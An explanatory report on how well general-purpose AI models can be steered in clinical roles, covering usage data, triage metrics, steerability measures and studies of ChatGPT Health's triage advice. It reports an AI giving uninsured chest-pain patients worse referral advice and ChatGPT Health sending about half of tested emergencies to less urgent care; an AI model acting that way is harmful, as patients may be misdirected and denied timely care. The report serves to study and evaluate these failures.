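# Steerability and safety of general-purpose AI models in clinical use

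## What changes when a general-purpose model is given a medical job?

A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many different tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, each of which can draft a letter, correct a computer program and answer a question about chest pain. Companies and hospitals now give such models clinical roles, which are medical jobs with a known user, task and setting. Examples include telling a patient how urgently to seek care, helping a doctor choose a drug and describing an X-ray. Steerability is the degree to which an instruction changes a model's behaviour in the intended way and by the intended amount, without changing anything else. It matters in medicine because whoever assigns the job also has to prevent harm to patients and see that some patients do not fare worse than others.

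Older medical AI leaves much less room for instructions than a general-purpose model does. A typical device takes an electrocardiogram and returns a risk score for one heart condition. The manufacturer fixes the input, the output and the score that triggers the alarm, and tests that combination before selling it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as structural. Older predictive models usually depend on predefined inputs and outputs, while language models combine notes, records and other mixed material and produce their answers probabilistically.

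Nobody sets a threshold for urgency in a general-purpose model, but the model applies one when it sends one patient to the emergency department and tells another to wait until Monday. A model's default priorities are the trade-offs its decisions imply when nobody has stated any, and a hospital that installs the model may not know what they are.

### How widely doctors and patients use these models

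The largest count of doctors' use of language models comes from a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. They analysed the logs of OpenEvidence, a US platform on which language models answer clinicians' questions and cite research and guidelines. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), the platform's monthly active clinicians rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period, about 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent some 270 million queries. Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis of only 13.9%. Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions.

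Doctors often ask AI about fields other than their own. Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that the share of such questions ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency doctors. Less experienced clinicians also ask more questions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports 43.4 queries a month for clinicians with less than ten years in practice and 29.9 for those with twenty or more. The usual safeguard is that a doctor reviews the answer, but a junior doctor or one working outside his or her specialty is presumably less likely to catch a mistake.

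Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the de-identified data but did not fund the work. A language model sorted the queries by purpose. The logs record clinicians' questions but not patient outcomes. Use has probably grown since. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports more than 42 million questions in October 2026. A broader survey by the American Medical Association (2026) found that 81% of US physicians use some form of AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, most commonly to summarise research and write clinical notes.

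Patients are a far larger group. More than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's figure for January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI also estimates that its US users sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's care. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports this estimate but cautions that the company did not explain how it identified the messages. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the year's top health technology hazard, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026).

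### Who shapes the model's behaviour

A hospital's website might use a chat assistant to tell patients how soon they need care. The developer of the underlying model shapes its behaviour first. It trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model reproduces patterns in a very large body of text, then trains it further to give answers that human raters prefer. The developer or a company further down the supply chain can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as past triage notes.

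That next company is the product builder, which turns the model into something a hospital can buy. Its main tool is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The builder can add worked examples to the prompt, a few sample cases with the desired answers, for the model to imitate without retraining. It can also supply retrieved documents, passages that search software finds in a chosen library and places beside the question. Singh, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Centering health equity in large language model deployment*, warned early that purchasers would get products already containing such prompts. If a vendor writes an inequitable prompt, every hospital that buys the product receives it.

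There is a dispute over whether the product builder's layer improves the answers. A *Nature Medicine* study of June 2026 found that general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could outperform OpenEvidence and another specialised tool on several medical benchmarks. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*, OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unfit to judge decision-support tools and accused the researchers of a conflict of interest and of neglecting the risk that test questions had leaked into training data.

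The hospital can write its own system prompt, connect its own protocols and decide which staff may use the tool. OpenAI sells hospitals a version of ChatGPT as a "governed workspace", which connects to internal documents and preserves existing access permissions. Singh and colleagues describe a forum where hospitals that use Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, share their prompts. All this assumes that doctors reach the model through the hospital, and often they don't. Stanford Medicine (2026) observes that doctors frequently bypass the IT departments that would normally vet a clinical tool. According to Avvenire, NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence only after clinicians had started using it on their own.

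The clinician steers the model through user messages, choosing which facts about the patient to include, how to phrase the question, and whether to press for a different answer. The clinician also decides whether to act on the result. A patient using a consumer chatbot can steer it the same way but knows less about which facts matter. Some products also add settings. ChatGPT, for instance, asks by default before it draws on medical records that the user has connected. The hospital has no say in this consumer setting, where, as Patil and colleagues point out, much of the real-world medical use of language models happens.

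### One answer in three roles

Suppose someone reports a sharp pain in the side when breathing in, and the model replies that a strained muscle is the most likely cause, while a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) is less likely but possible. This is reasonable decision support for an emergency doctor, because it includes the dangerous possibility and the doctor can order a blood test or scan to check for it. A patient at home late in the evening may take the same answer to mean that they can go to bed. A patient-facing triage assistant has to say what to do and how soon, and here it should send the patient for urgent assessment even though a muscle strain is more likely.

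The danger is real, although the best-known case is so far only an allegation. A Florida man has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, as Fierce Healthcare reported in July 2026. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people with symptoms may well use it that way.

The sentence "probably a strained muscle" would fail for a different reason in image reading. A radiologist who asks a model about a chest scan wants to know what is visible on the scan. If the model takes its answer from the referring doctor's note, the radiologist gets that doctor's guess back as if it were independent evidence. Patil and colleagues therefore want studies of models that handle both text and images to report errors separately for each type of input and for combinations of the two, including how the model resolves conflicts between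 text and image.

They also sort medical tasks by risk. Drafting notes and patient leaflets for a clinician to check is lower risk, structured radiology reporting is in the middle, and autonomous triage, diagnosis and symptom assessment for patients are the highest risk. They count autonomy separately, since a model that drafts an order for a doctor to sign poses less risk than one that places the order. Doctors seem to make a similar distinction. The American Medical Association found that physicians generally support patients using AI for general health questions, but nearly half strongly oppose patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results.

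Test results from one role do not automatically apply to another, because the role changes what counts as a good answer. On one benchmark, ChatGPT Health sent 51.6% of true emergencies to less urgent care than they needed. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested the doctor-facing platform on 60 vignettes (short written patient cases) from the same benchmark and found that it tended towards caution. Even within decision support, a test may not reflect the work the model will do. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions. Its own blinded evaluation used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had actually asked.

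### Measuring a decision

A few statistics distinguish what a model can infer about patients from how it uses that information. In this invented example, 1,000 people with chest pain consult a triage model, and 200 have a condition that needs emergency care. The model estimates each person's probability of having such a condition. The three columns on the right show the results if the model flags everyone in that row and the rows above it.

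| Stated risk | With the condition | Without it | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 120 | 40 | 60% | 5% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 40 | 120 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 11% | 30 | 240 | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 400 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, and specificity is one minus this rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most patients don't have the condition. If 200 out of 1,000 people had an emergency, a model that flagged nobody would miss every emergency and still have an accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

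Each pair of sensitivity and false-alarm rate is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of these points, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarises how well the model ranks patients by risk. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is 0.87, which means that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has an 87% chance of having a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, if ties count as half.

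A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The model in the table is well calibrated, since 120 of the 160 people it gives a 75% risk have the condition. If every stated probability were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.87. But a hospital that sends in everyone above 20% would then send in only the people in the top row, and sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60%.

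Which row is best depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the third row does the least harm. Its 10 missed cases count as 100 and its 400 false alarms as 400, for a total of 500, compared with 560 for the second row and 840 for the first. If a missed case is only twice as bad, the first row does the least harm, with a total of 200, compared with 240 for the second and 420 for the third. Patient-facing triage plausibly calls for the higher weight, while a lower one might suit a model that prompts a second look at scans a radiologist will read anyway. Balanced accuracy is highest for the second row, which does the least harm only when a missed case is between three and eight times as bad as a false alarm. The AUROC is 0.87 for every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. If a chat assistant gives only advice, without probabilities,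 an evaluator sees a single operating point and has to change the assistant's instructions to find out whether it can move to another.

### Control, harm and equity

A general-purpose model in a clinical role has to meet three requirements. The people responsible for it must be able to set its behaviour and rely on that behaviour not to change (controllability). It must not injure patients through its advice or omissions (harm prevention). Its use should not leave some groups in worse health than others (equitable outcomes). These requirements can conflict, even in the small example above.

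When the emergency department is full, a manager might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to send in only the clearest cases. A fully controllable model would then move from the second row of the table to the first and miss 80 emergencies instead of 40. A model that resisted the instruction would avoid the 40 additional misses, but the same resistance would hinder a hospital that asked for more caution.

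Equity can conflict with both of the other aims. Suppose the stated risks are accurate for native speakers but half what they should be for people who write in a second language. Under the 20% rule, the model finds 80% of emergencies among native speakers and 60% among second-language writers. Lowering the threshold to 10% for everyone lets the model find 80% among second-language writers, but raises the false-alarm rate among native speakers from 20% to 50%. Lowering it only for second-language writers avoids those extra false alarms, but the hospital then has to instruct the model to apply different rules to different groups and rely on it to identify them correctly.

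Sometimes a single fact about the patient leads a model to give worse advice. Singh and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the symptoms of high-risk chest pain and the patient's insurance status. It sent insured patients to the emergency department, but told uninsured patients to go either there or to a community health centre, which is cheaper but the wrong place for that pain. A product builder could prevent this by keeping insurance status out of the prompt, but the model then couldn't take it into account when an uninsured patient asked where to find affordable follow-up care.

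## What is steerability, and how is it measured?

Suppose a hospital instructs a model to rewrite its discharge leaflets for readers with about six years of schooling. A steerable model would simplify the text to that level and no further, without changing the doses, warnings or tone. Most published measures check only some of these requirements, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

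The simplest measure of steerability is how often a model's output fits the instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) defines a steerability score as the share of a model's statements that support the views of the persona, or type of person, it was told to imitate. GPT-4 judged which of two opposing views each statement supported, and human raters checked a sample. The score doesn't account for what the model would have written without the instruction. If a triage assistant already sends nearly everyone to the emergency department, an instruction to be cautious will score highly even if it has no effect.

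### Measuring change from a baseline

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures steerability by comparing each model's answers with and without instructions. The IBM team tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 persona dimensions, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They asked each model whether it would say certain things, such as that it takes a haphazard approach to tasks. Then they added one or more principles to the system prompt, such as the importance of doing a thorough job, and asked again.

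The answers give the model's profile, which is an estimated probability distribution for how often it shows the trait. The steerability index for the positive direction is:

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

p is the profile without steering, and pₖ is the profile after steering with k principles. p⁺ and p⁻ are the profiles of hypothetical models that always and never show the trait, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. The index for the negative direction uses principles that express the opposite trait and is calculated from distances to p⁻. A value below zero means the model moved in the wrong direction.

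If a single percentage stands for each profile, a model that gives the cautious answer 60% of the time without instructions and 85% with them has an index of 0.25. A model that starts at 95% can't score more than 0.05, however well it follows the instruction. A low index can therefore mean that the prompt had little effect or that the model was already close to the behavior the prompt asked for.

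Miehling and colleagues found that some baselines were almost at one end of the scale, and that most models moved more easily in one direction than in the other. A single principle moved Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. If clinical behaviour is similarly lopsided, a hospital that has made a model more cautious can't assume that it could make the model less cautious by the same amount. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no questions about personality may be a poor guide to what a model writes at length. They also measured each trait separately, so their index can't detect side effects on other traits.

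Another limitation is that the index rewards any movement in the requested direction, even when the model should not change its response. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) has a stricter test for models that can ask the user a clarifying question. The researchers changed the stated penalties and worked out whether the best course of action for each query gained a clarifying question, lost one or stayed the same. A model scores well if its own actions change in the same way on the same queries. The equivalent in triage is to state in the prompt how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, then compare that ratio with the one implied by the model's decisions.

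### What users can get a model to produce

In those tests, researchers wrote the instructions. Patients and doctors write their own, and a model may be capable of a good answer that they never manage to obtain. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a model's shortfall accordingly:

best possible result − user's result = (best possible result − best result the model can produce) + (best result the model can produce − user's result)

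The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. A model whose training data contained nothing about a rare tropical disease has a producibility gap for patients who have that disease. If the model would name the disease once the patient mentioned a recent trip, but the patient doesn't think to mention the trip, the model has a steerability gap.

To isolate the steerability gap, the researchers asked people to make a model reproduce one of its own outputs, which ensured that the model was capable of producing it. In the main study, 277 participants had five attempts at each of 554 images from ten image generators. Raters found the reproductions unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal image than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Much of the improvement came from having several tries.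 A language model that rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing the goal image achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants tried to make a model rewrite a news headline to match a goal headline, without using the goal's new words in their prompts. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was no more reliable than the first. The ban made the task harder than ordinary use, but participants could see the goal headline, whereas a patient with chest pain doesn't know what the right answer looks like.

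A less capable model can get a perfect score under this definition. A triage assistant that told everyone to call an ambulance would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best answer it could produce. The researchers showed a milder version of this effect by restricting the random starting points of an image generator. People found it easier to steer, but it could match a narrower range of images. A hospital that compares products on steerability therefore also needs to know what each one can do.

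### Miscalibration and side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure direction, size and side effects together for one task, which is rewriting text. They describe each text with four numbers between 0 and 1, for reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. The source text, the target text that the user wants and the model's output are then three points in a four-dimensional space. Call them s, t and o. The steering error is the straight-line distance between t and o, and the researchers split it into two parts:

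miscalibration = (part of t − o that runs along the requested change) / (length of t − s)

side effects = (part of t − o at right angles to the requested change) / (length of o − s)

Miscalibration is the overshoot or shortfall relative to the change the user requested. The side-effect score, which the researchers call orthogonality, is the sideways movement relative to the model's total movement. Both are ideally zero.

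Their measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

On their reading-difficulty scale, 0 corresponds to grade 2.8 and 1 to grade 12.9. Suppose the hospital's leaflet has a reading difficulty of 0.8, or about grade 11, and a formality of 0.6. The hospital asks for a difficulty of 0.4, about grade 7, and no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.3. Difficulty has dropped by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality has also dropped by 0.3, which makes the total movement √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 and the side-effect score 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

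Real models did about as badly on side effects as the one in this example. The main test contained 2,048 requests, each for three changes at once, in the form "make this slightly longer and much more formal". Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score, at 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but size made little difference to side effects. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 0.455 for the version with 70 billion. GPT-4.1's median steering error was 0.429, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked a level at random in each dimension.

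The side-effect score probably overstates side effects when a request contains several changes. If a user asks for two equal changes, and the model makes one perfectly and the other not at all, the formula again gives 0.71, even though the model altered nothing the user wanted left alone. Some of the 0.718 may therefore reflect uneven compliance rather than unwanted changes.

A simpler test avoids this ambiguity by using only reading difficulty and formality and requesting a change in just one of them. Llama-3.1-8B had a mean side-effect score of only 0.147 on this test, but in 13.2% of cases it had copied the source text unchanged, which causes no side effects. Chang and colleagues then trained the model further with a reward for low steering error. The copying stopped and the mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the side-effect score rose slightly, to 0.160.

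On the main test, telling the model to change nothing else still left severe side effects. Generating up to 128 versions per request and keeping the best one worked better. This suggests what Vafa and colleagues call a steerability gap, because the model can produce better rewrites but rarely does so on the first try.

### Reading level in text for patients

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The median steering error was 0.404 for requests that went along with this tendency, such as "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as "harder to read and less formal". GPT-4.1 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families showed the same pattern.

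A text's formality and reading grade don't have to rise or fall together. The formality measure counts parts of speech, so nouns and articles raise it while pronouns and verbs lower it. The reading grade depends only on the length of words and sentences. In one example, the retrained model made a text both more formal and easier to read by using more nouns and cutting the average sentence length from 22.5 words to 12.5.

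Hospitals often want this difficult combination, for example in a consent form that should be easy to read but still sound official. The tests used news stories, novels, television recaps and social media posts, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in medical text. The four numbers also didn't measure whether the rewritten text kept the original facts.

Losing information would matter more to a patient than a change of tone. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 533 common health questions and found that they mostly missed the requested reading level. To check accuracy, the researchers had a second model use each answer to solve a multiple-choice question, which was difficult if the answer left out the essential fact. Training models to write more simply made their answers much easier to read but often less accurate, because they oversimplified. For example,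 a leaflet on painkillers could reach the requested reading level by leaving out the sentence about people who take blood thinners.

Newer models also start from different reading levels. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested models on teaching simulated patients what to do after leaving hospital. The target reading level for patient education is grade 6 to 8. GPT-5.4-mini averaged grade 10.57 and GPT-5.5 averaged 8.51, while the Qwen3 models and MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, ranged from 6.47 to 7.90. These figures show how far each model would have to move to reach the target, but they don't measure steerability, which would require comparing the output with a requested reading level. GPT-5.4-mini would have to come down by more than two grades, although every GPT-5 model scored at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity.

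### Do newer models still have side effects?

The newest models in Chang and colleagues' study were GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, so its scores don't describe the leading models of late 2026. More recent research suggests that side effects persist, although much of it uses open models and different steering methods.

The closest comparison is *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026), which studied ordinary prompts. It identified 12 style features that developers often request, such as "friendly" or "concise", and measured how asking for one affected the others in synthetic conversations. Asking for concise answers, as a busy emergency doctor might well do, significantly reduced how expert the answers seemed to a language model acting as judge. The study measured perceived expertise, so it doesn't show whether the concise answers were also less correct.

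Other researchers use activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it processes text. A hospital that buys a commercial service usually can't do this because it lacks access to the model's internals. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, examined 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one behaviour often changed others. Many effects were asymmetric, meaning that steering one behaviour could change a second even if steering the second didn't change the first. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour the researchers steered. They could predict the direction of most effects from the unsteered model, so a developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first.

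Evaluators can only find side effects in properties they measure. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) recommends checking general abilities and also properties closely related to the target, including on unfamiliar kinds of input. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) likewise covers language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) shows the value of the wider check. It tested a form of activation steering intended to keep a model from acquiring unwanted traits during fine-tuning. When the steering targeted hallucination (making up facts), scores for coherence and on a general-knowledge exam barely changed. But the success rate of harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 percentage points in all three models, far more than hallucination did. More refusals of harmful requests may be welcome, but they were not the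 purpose of the intervention. A hospital that only repeated a set of exam questions afterward would have missed this change.

### Steering a triage decision

Isaac Kohane, a physician and biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard Medical School, applied the idea of steerability to choosing which of two patients should get an earlier primary care appointment (*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2024). GPT-4o wrote 1,800 short descriptions of imaginary patients, and Kohane drew 200 random pairs from them. He chose a patient from each pair, and his choices served as the standard. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the same 200 choices three times each. Next, he gave the models his decisions on 100 other pairs as examples, told them to generalise from these, and repeated the three runs.

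Kohane argues that no single correct ordering exists, because doctors weigh urgency, years of life and cost differently. His choices therefore reflect one possible set of priorities. He has since begun to collect decisions from many more people through the Human Values Project.

Two judges who choose between two patients will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

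If both judges pick the first patient half the time, chance alone produces 50% agreement. If they actually agree on 117 of 200 pairs, or 58.5%, then κ = (0.585 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index (ACI) combines two changes in kappa. Let C be the average kappa between each run and the clinician's choices. Let P be the average kappa between one run and another, which with three runs means the average over three pairs of runs. Then:

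ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before)

The weight λ determines how much consistency between runs counts compared with agreement with the standard. Kohane set it to 1, so the ACI can range from −4 to 4. The table shows the results for the 100 examples and for a separate experiment in which he told the models to rank patients by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years of life but give less weight to those in poor health.

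| Steering method | Model | C before | C after | P before | P after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 100 examples | Gemini | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| 100 examples | Claude | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Rank by QALYs | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Rank by QALYs | Gemini | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.59 |
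| Rank by QALYs | Claude | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

For GPT-4o with examples, the calculation is (0.26 − 0.17) + 1 × (0.19 − (−0.14)) = 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42. More than three quarters of the score comes from consistency. Recalculating some other rows from the table gives scores that differ from Kohane's by about 0.01, because he rounded the figures. Gemini's agreement after the QALY instruction is 0.13 in one of his tables and 0.013 in another.

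Given the same 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the clinician more, while Gemini and Claude agreed with him less. If the model and the clinician each picked the first patient half the time, GPT-4o's matches with his choices would rise from about 117 to 126, Gemini's would fall from 123 to 114, and Claude's would fall from 117 to 105. Claude's agreement fell most on the pairs marked as easy, where kappa dropped from 0.22 to 0.04.

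These differences are slight for an experiment this small. GPT-4o's kappa rose by 0.09, but its standard deviation between runs was 0.17 before the examples and 0.12 after them. Kohane warns against using the results to rank the models. He also did not measure how well a second doctor would have matched his choices, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. He ran the tests in July 2024 through the companies' chat websites, with up to 200 decisions per session, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

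Kohane also asked the models to explain their choices. In one pair, a 43-year-old had breast cancer and a 71-year-old had Alzheimer's disease. Both GPT-4o and Gemini cited the principle of favouring the worst-off, but GPT-4o chose the patient with cancer and Gemini chose the patient with Alzheimer's. Explanations given afterwards may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Even so, this example suggests that a hospital can't predict a model's choices just by naming an ethical principle in the system prompt.

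### Consistent but wrong

With the QALY instruction, GPT-4o had an ACI of 1.07, the highest in the study, even though its agreement with the clinician fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Its three runs had become identical, which added 1.14 to the score and far outweighed the 0.08 loss in agreement. Any weight λ above about 0.07 would have given GPT-4o a positive score, so the choice of λ = 1 is not the main reason the score was positive. Claude's ACI was also positive, although its agreement with the clinician had fallen almost to zero.

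Consistency matters in triage because a patient's place in the queue shouldn't depend on which run of the model handled the case. But a model that always chose the younger patient would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Measuring agreement with the standard already rewards useful consistency, since runs that all match the clinician also match one another. Adding P as a separate term also rewards repeating the same mistakes. It would be safer to report C and P separately and to reject any change that lowers C, however much it raises P.

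An ACI of zero is also ambiguous, because a model can receive it either by matching the standard from the start or by failing to adapt to it. In another test, Kohane drew patients from three groups with increasingly serious illnesses. Claude matched his order on all 20 pairs both before and after it received 81 examples, so its ACI was 0. He then changed the standard so that patients with eye pain came first, and repeated the procedure. Claude's agreement stayed at 0.31 after the examples, so its ACI was again 0. GPT-4o's ACI fell from 0.31 to −0.48 when the standard changed.

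The QALY result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o followed the instruction, because Kohane told the models to rank patients by QALYs but compared their answers with his ordinary clinical judgement. He points out that seeing a patient one day earlier usually makes little difference to QALYs, so a sensible doctor might not have changed any decisions. GPT-4o may have differed from him because it ranked the patients correctly by QALYs, or because it used a cruder rule, such as putting younger patients first. To find out, he would have needed a separate QALY ranking of the 200 pairs.

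## Does a more steerable model make more accurate decisions?

Triage provides a clearer test of whether a model has followed an instruction than Kohane's QALY experiment did. Once a hospital states how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, an evaluator can calculate the risk above which a patient should go to the emergency department and check whether a model's decisions match that threshold. The same calculation shows why steering can make a triage model both safer and less accurate.

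### From a risk estimate to a referral

A triage decision combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgement about when to act. Let p be the probability that a caller needs emergency care, M the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm. Advice to stay at home does harm only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is p × M. A referral is wasteful only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Referral is the better choice when:

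p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the referral threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should refer anyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. Two doctors can therefore both correctly put a caller's risk at 12% and still disagree about referral, because they weigh missed cases against false alarms differently.

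Suppose 1,000 people call a triage line and 50 of them have an emergency. The table compares two invented settings for the same model.

| | Low-referral setting | High-referral setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Emergencies missed | 26 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 87.9% | 80.8% |

The high-referral setting avoids 23.5 missed emergencies but adds 95 false alarms. It is therefore the better setting if a missed emergency counts more than about four times as much as a false alarm (95 / 23.5 ≈ 4). Most people would presumably put the ratio higher than that, yet the setting lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

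Accuracy weights a missed emergency and an unnecessary trip equally (1:1), which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A well-calibrated model is most accurate at that threshold, so steering it towards any other ratio cannot raise its accuracy and may lower it, even when the new decisions are exactly what the hospital wants.

The best setting also depends on what share of callers have an emergency. If 200 of the 1,000 callers had one, the high-referral setting would avoid 94 missed emergencies and add 80 false alarms, so it would be better even if a missed emergency were no worse than a false alarm.

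*CRS-Triage* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model trained on emergency department records. Increasing the penalty for under-triage during training reduced under-triage but increased over-triage. The larger penalties also slightly lowered the model's Macro-F1, an accuracy-like score averaged over the urgency levels. Penalizing both errors equally slightly improved the score but raised under-triage above the standard version's 9.6%. A buyer who compared the versions on Macro-F1 alone would have picked the equal-penalty version, despite its higher rate of under-triage.

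### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

The 48% and 10% in the example come from a test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice. A team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran the test in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched the product. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

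The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. The team prompted the model to give a short explanation, one of four letters for the level of care, and a confidence percentage, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

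Three physicians set the correct answers. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level of care, and for the other half they accepted two neighbouring levels. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct answer.

| Correct level of care | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
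| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The figures 35% and 48% in the paper's abstract are the shares of correct answers, but they are easy to misread as failure rates because they come right after a mention of the most dangerous failures. The failure rates are 64.8% for patients who could have stayed at home and 51.6% for emergencies.

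All 33 missed emergencies received advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. However, the paper's supplementary tables show that the 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, each with 16 variants, which described two conditions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and all five occurred when the prompt included test results.

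One of the paper's reviewers made the same objection in the published peer reviews, arguing that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if race, sex and the other variations barely affect the answer. In response to an earlier question about the number of emergencies, the researchers had also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health was right in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses users' emergencies, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

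The asthma failures are still serious. Some of the explanations mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the patient "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring.

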